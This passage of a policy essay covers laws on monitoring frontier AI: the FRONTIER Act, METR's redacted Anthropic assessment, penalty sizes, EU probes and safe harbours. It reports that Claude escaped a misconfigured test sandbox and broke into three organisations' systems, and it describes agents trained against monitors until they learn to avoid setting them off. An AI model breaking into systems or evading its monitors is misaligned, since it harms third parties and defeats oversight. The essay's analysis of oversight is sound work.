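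METR avoids the problem of fees by not charging them. It relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. It is also fairly well funded for a nonprofit, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. But donors can't grant it access to AI companies, so a legal right of access would do more for its independence than any change in who funds it.

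Developers' concern about security is fair, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key to publicly available models and had later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Anthropic's arrangement limits the damage from a leak by keeping the embedded team's work from other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

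The FRONTIER Act also protects IVOs from lawsuits, but the protection goes too far. If an AI model causes a catastrophe, the IVO that assessed the model is liable only for deaths and serious injuries, and only if the victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is necessary, because a single claim could bankrupt an IVO and few organisations would take that risk. But under this clause a careless IVO would owe nothing, and a company that lost $1 billion in property could not sue even a dishonest one. A cap on damages would protect IVOs while leaving them a financial reason to be careful.

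### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than about monitoring, but it is the best example so far of what happens when an outsider gets extensive access and can publish much less than it sees.

METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as explaining that it submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most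 informative. METR was free to state its conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it could not overrule a redaction.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is plausible given the subject, but a company with something to hide could give the same one, and readers of the public version cannot tell which is the case.

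METR's review of four developers' internal risks earlier in the year went better, and METR could state in its report that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The November assessment began before Anthropic's embedded evaluator scheme and wasn't part of it. Under that scheme, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

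Monitoring should be easier to report on than research speed, because figures about monitoring can't help a rival build a better model. To use invented figures, a developer might report that its monitor covers 98% of sessions and misses 12% of planted cases, and that people open alerts after a median of nine minutes. Describing the missed cases would be dangerous, because people and perhaps future models could learn how to evade the monitor. A law could therefore require developers to publish the figures but let them keep the cases secret.

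The FRONTIER Act doesn't make that distinction. It lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms" from published reports. These plainly include monitors, so a company might redact a monitor's error rates too. But the bill provides a remedy that METR lacked. Officials can obtain an IVO's full report, and the U.S. attorney general or a participating state's attorney general can ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that seems too broad. The department has 30 days to decide. A developer that kept publishing an improperly redacted report would risk a daily fine.

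### Whether the penalties are large enough

California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law's full duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue. For a developer with that revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, the same proportion as a $100 fine for someone who earns $50,000 a year.

A company that cares only about money will obey if

chance of punishment × size of the penalty > cost of obeying

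The monitor in the earlier example costs $3.65 million a year to run on a million sessions a day. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be to make running it cheaper than going without it.

| Penalty | Most it could cost in a year | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single fine under SB 53 | $1 million | None is high enough |
| Daily fines under the FRONTIER Act | $365 million | 1% |
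| 3% of a $20 billion turnover under the EU's AI Act | $600 million | About 0.6% |

The last two rows assume the maximum penalty, which courts and regulators seldom impose. If the real penalty were a tenth of the maximum, the chances of being caught would have to be 10% and about 6%. A yearly audit could still be enough, since a missing monitor is easy to find. Counting violations by the day matters much more here than the $1 million figure. A state could make the penalty serious by keeping the same fine but charging it for every day without a monitor.

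Even a fine of $1 million a day may be too little when a developer is in a hurry. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns about $55 million a day. If waiting for a working monitor delays a new model that would add 5% to revenue, the company loses about $2.7 million a day, so it would save money by launching without the monitor and paying the fine. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by also letting the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to comply that a developer can't get out of by paying a fine.

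Flat fines are also hardest on the smallest firms a law covers. A full year of daily fines would be under 2% of revenue for the $20 billion company, but 18 times the revenue of Firm B, the hypothetical developer that spends $500 million a year and has $20 million in sales. The EU's percentage is fairer between large companies, but 3% of Firm B's sales would be only $600,000. The AI Act avoids such a low maximum by setting it at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

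Under the FRONTIER Act, both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who have opted in could sue, which is valuable when the White House prefers voluntary measures. But a federal suit over the same violation would pause the state's suit, so a weak federal case that ended in a small penalty might leave the state with nothing to pursue.

Chinese power plants had an incentive to falsify their records. To avoid giving AI developers the same incentive, a monitoring law should punish an altered log more severely than a missing monitor, and a missing monitor more severely than an incident that a working monitor failed to catch. A developer that detects an incident itself and reports it promptly should get a large reduction in its fine. Otherwise, the company with the best monitor will pay the most fines. The FRONTIER Act sets the same maximum penalty for nearly all its violations and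 leaves these distinctions to prosecutors and courts.

### The EU's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The EU may soon provide the first real test of large penalties for such failures. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, as early as December or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

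The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the answers on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies, and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments. The requests also covered outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico. EU officials are already asking about monitoring, although the AI Act doesn't explicitly require a monitor.

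Anthropic's incidents show why a monitoring duty has to cover contractors. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for Anthropic, misconfigured a test environment, so Claude could reach the real internet when it was supposed to be in a simulation. Claude then broke into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords. A law that covered only tests on the developer's own computers might not have applied to these incidents.

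The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, developers would be unwise to run a dangerous test without a monitor where EU law applies, whatever the Act says about tools. Otherwise, legislators would have to close the gap.

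A fine is a long way off, and politics may affect it. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to add to the tension. The Commission could reasonably accept a smaller fine, or none, in return for binding commitments to monitor every test in which a model can run commands, because those commitments would do more to prevent another break-in than a $600 million fine would.

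### Safe harbours for firms that use an approved tool

A safe harbour rewards firms that comply, rather than fining those that don't. It could also let a smaller firm be certain that it had done enough. O'Keefe and Frazier consider two such rewards, a presumption of compliance and protection from negligence suits. These should be kept separate because they affect different people.

The presumption mainly spares the regulator and the developer a dispute, while protection from negligence suits takes money from victims. If Hugging Face had suffered $50 million in damage (an invented figure), it would make little sense to deny it compensation because OpenAI had installed a certified monitor. The presumption is the better reward, at least until there is good evidence that approved monitors prevent most harm.

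O'Keefe and Frazier would protect only firms that use the tool properly and don't manipulate it to get a favourable result. A developer could manipulate a monitor by setting the alert threshold so high that few alerts ever appeared, moving its riskiest work to sessions the monitor can't see, or training its agents against the monitor until they learned to avoid setting it off. The last is the most worrying, because the monitor would keep running normally and its records would look excellent. A firm that wanted the safe harbour should have to declare that it had not used the monitor's verdicts in training, and let an auditor check.

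If regulators approved only one product, its maker could charge whatever the legal protection was worth, so O'Keefe and Frazier suggest waiting for several vendors. But with several to choose from, developers may prefer the monitor that raises the fewest alerts. Regulators can limit this by putting every product through the same secret test and publishing the error rates. They could also accept a developer's own monitor if it passes, since the leading companies' in-house systems may be better than anything on sale.

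A developer that changes its model, lets coverage fall or leaves alerts unopened should lose the protection of the presumption until it has fixed the problem and passed a new test.

### Whether regulators could do the checking

Much of this depends on institutions that barely exist. OpenAI proposed a framework for federal law in 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal describes how it would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors the rest depends on. The FRONTIER Act is more detailed but very demanding. It would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs and criteria for significant changes to models, and to set up confidential reporting systems.

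A Washington Examiner commentary, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends licensing private verifiers instead of paying government staff to run the tests, arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and must be developed fast. It adds that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That is a good reason to use their skills but a weaker reason to leave the final judgement to private bodies, and an agency without its own experts couldn't tell a good IVO from a bad one. The bill at least requires yearly reports to Congress on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

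A small office could check the developers' monitors. METR and Redwood had two people spend three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system, a total of six person-weeks. Doing the same at five developers every quarter would take 120 person-weeks a year, or fewer than three people working full time. An inspectorate would need several times that number to write reports, examine logs and deal with disputes as well. Hiring people who are good enough would be harder than finding the numbers, because developers want the same people and pay far more than a government does.

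Software could do much of the routine checking. A regulator's program could compare the computing records with the monitor's log every day, look for alerts that staff closed implausibly fast, and add planted cases at random times. It could detect a drop in coverage within hours, while a yearly auditor might find out months later. An AI model could also read raw sessions on the developer's computers and send the regulator only counts and short summaries. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar use of AI for information too sensitive to share directly.

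The regulator should avoid depending on the company it is inspecting for that software, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's July incident. A regulator that used OpenAI's model to check OpenAI's monitor might also miss whatever the monitor missed. A rival's model would solve both problems but raise fears about trade secrets. The best choice is probably a model with downloadable weights, even a somewhat less capable one, which the regulator could run on an isolated machine at the developer's site.

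People would still have to decide whether an ambiguous session was misconduct and whether a developer's explanation was good enough. Congress could pay them well without spending much. Ten inspectors at a generous $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, about what one large developer in the earlier example spends running its monitor. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee, but it covers only the cost of registering them.
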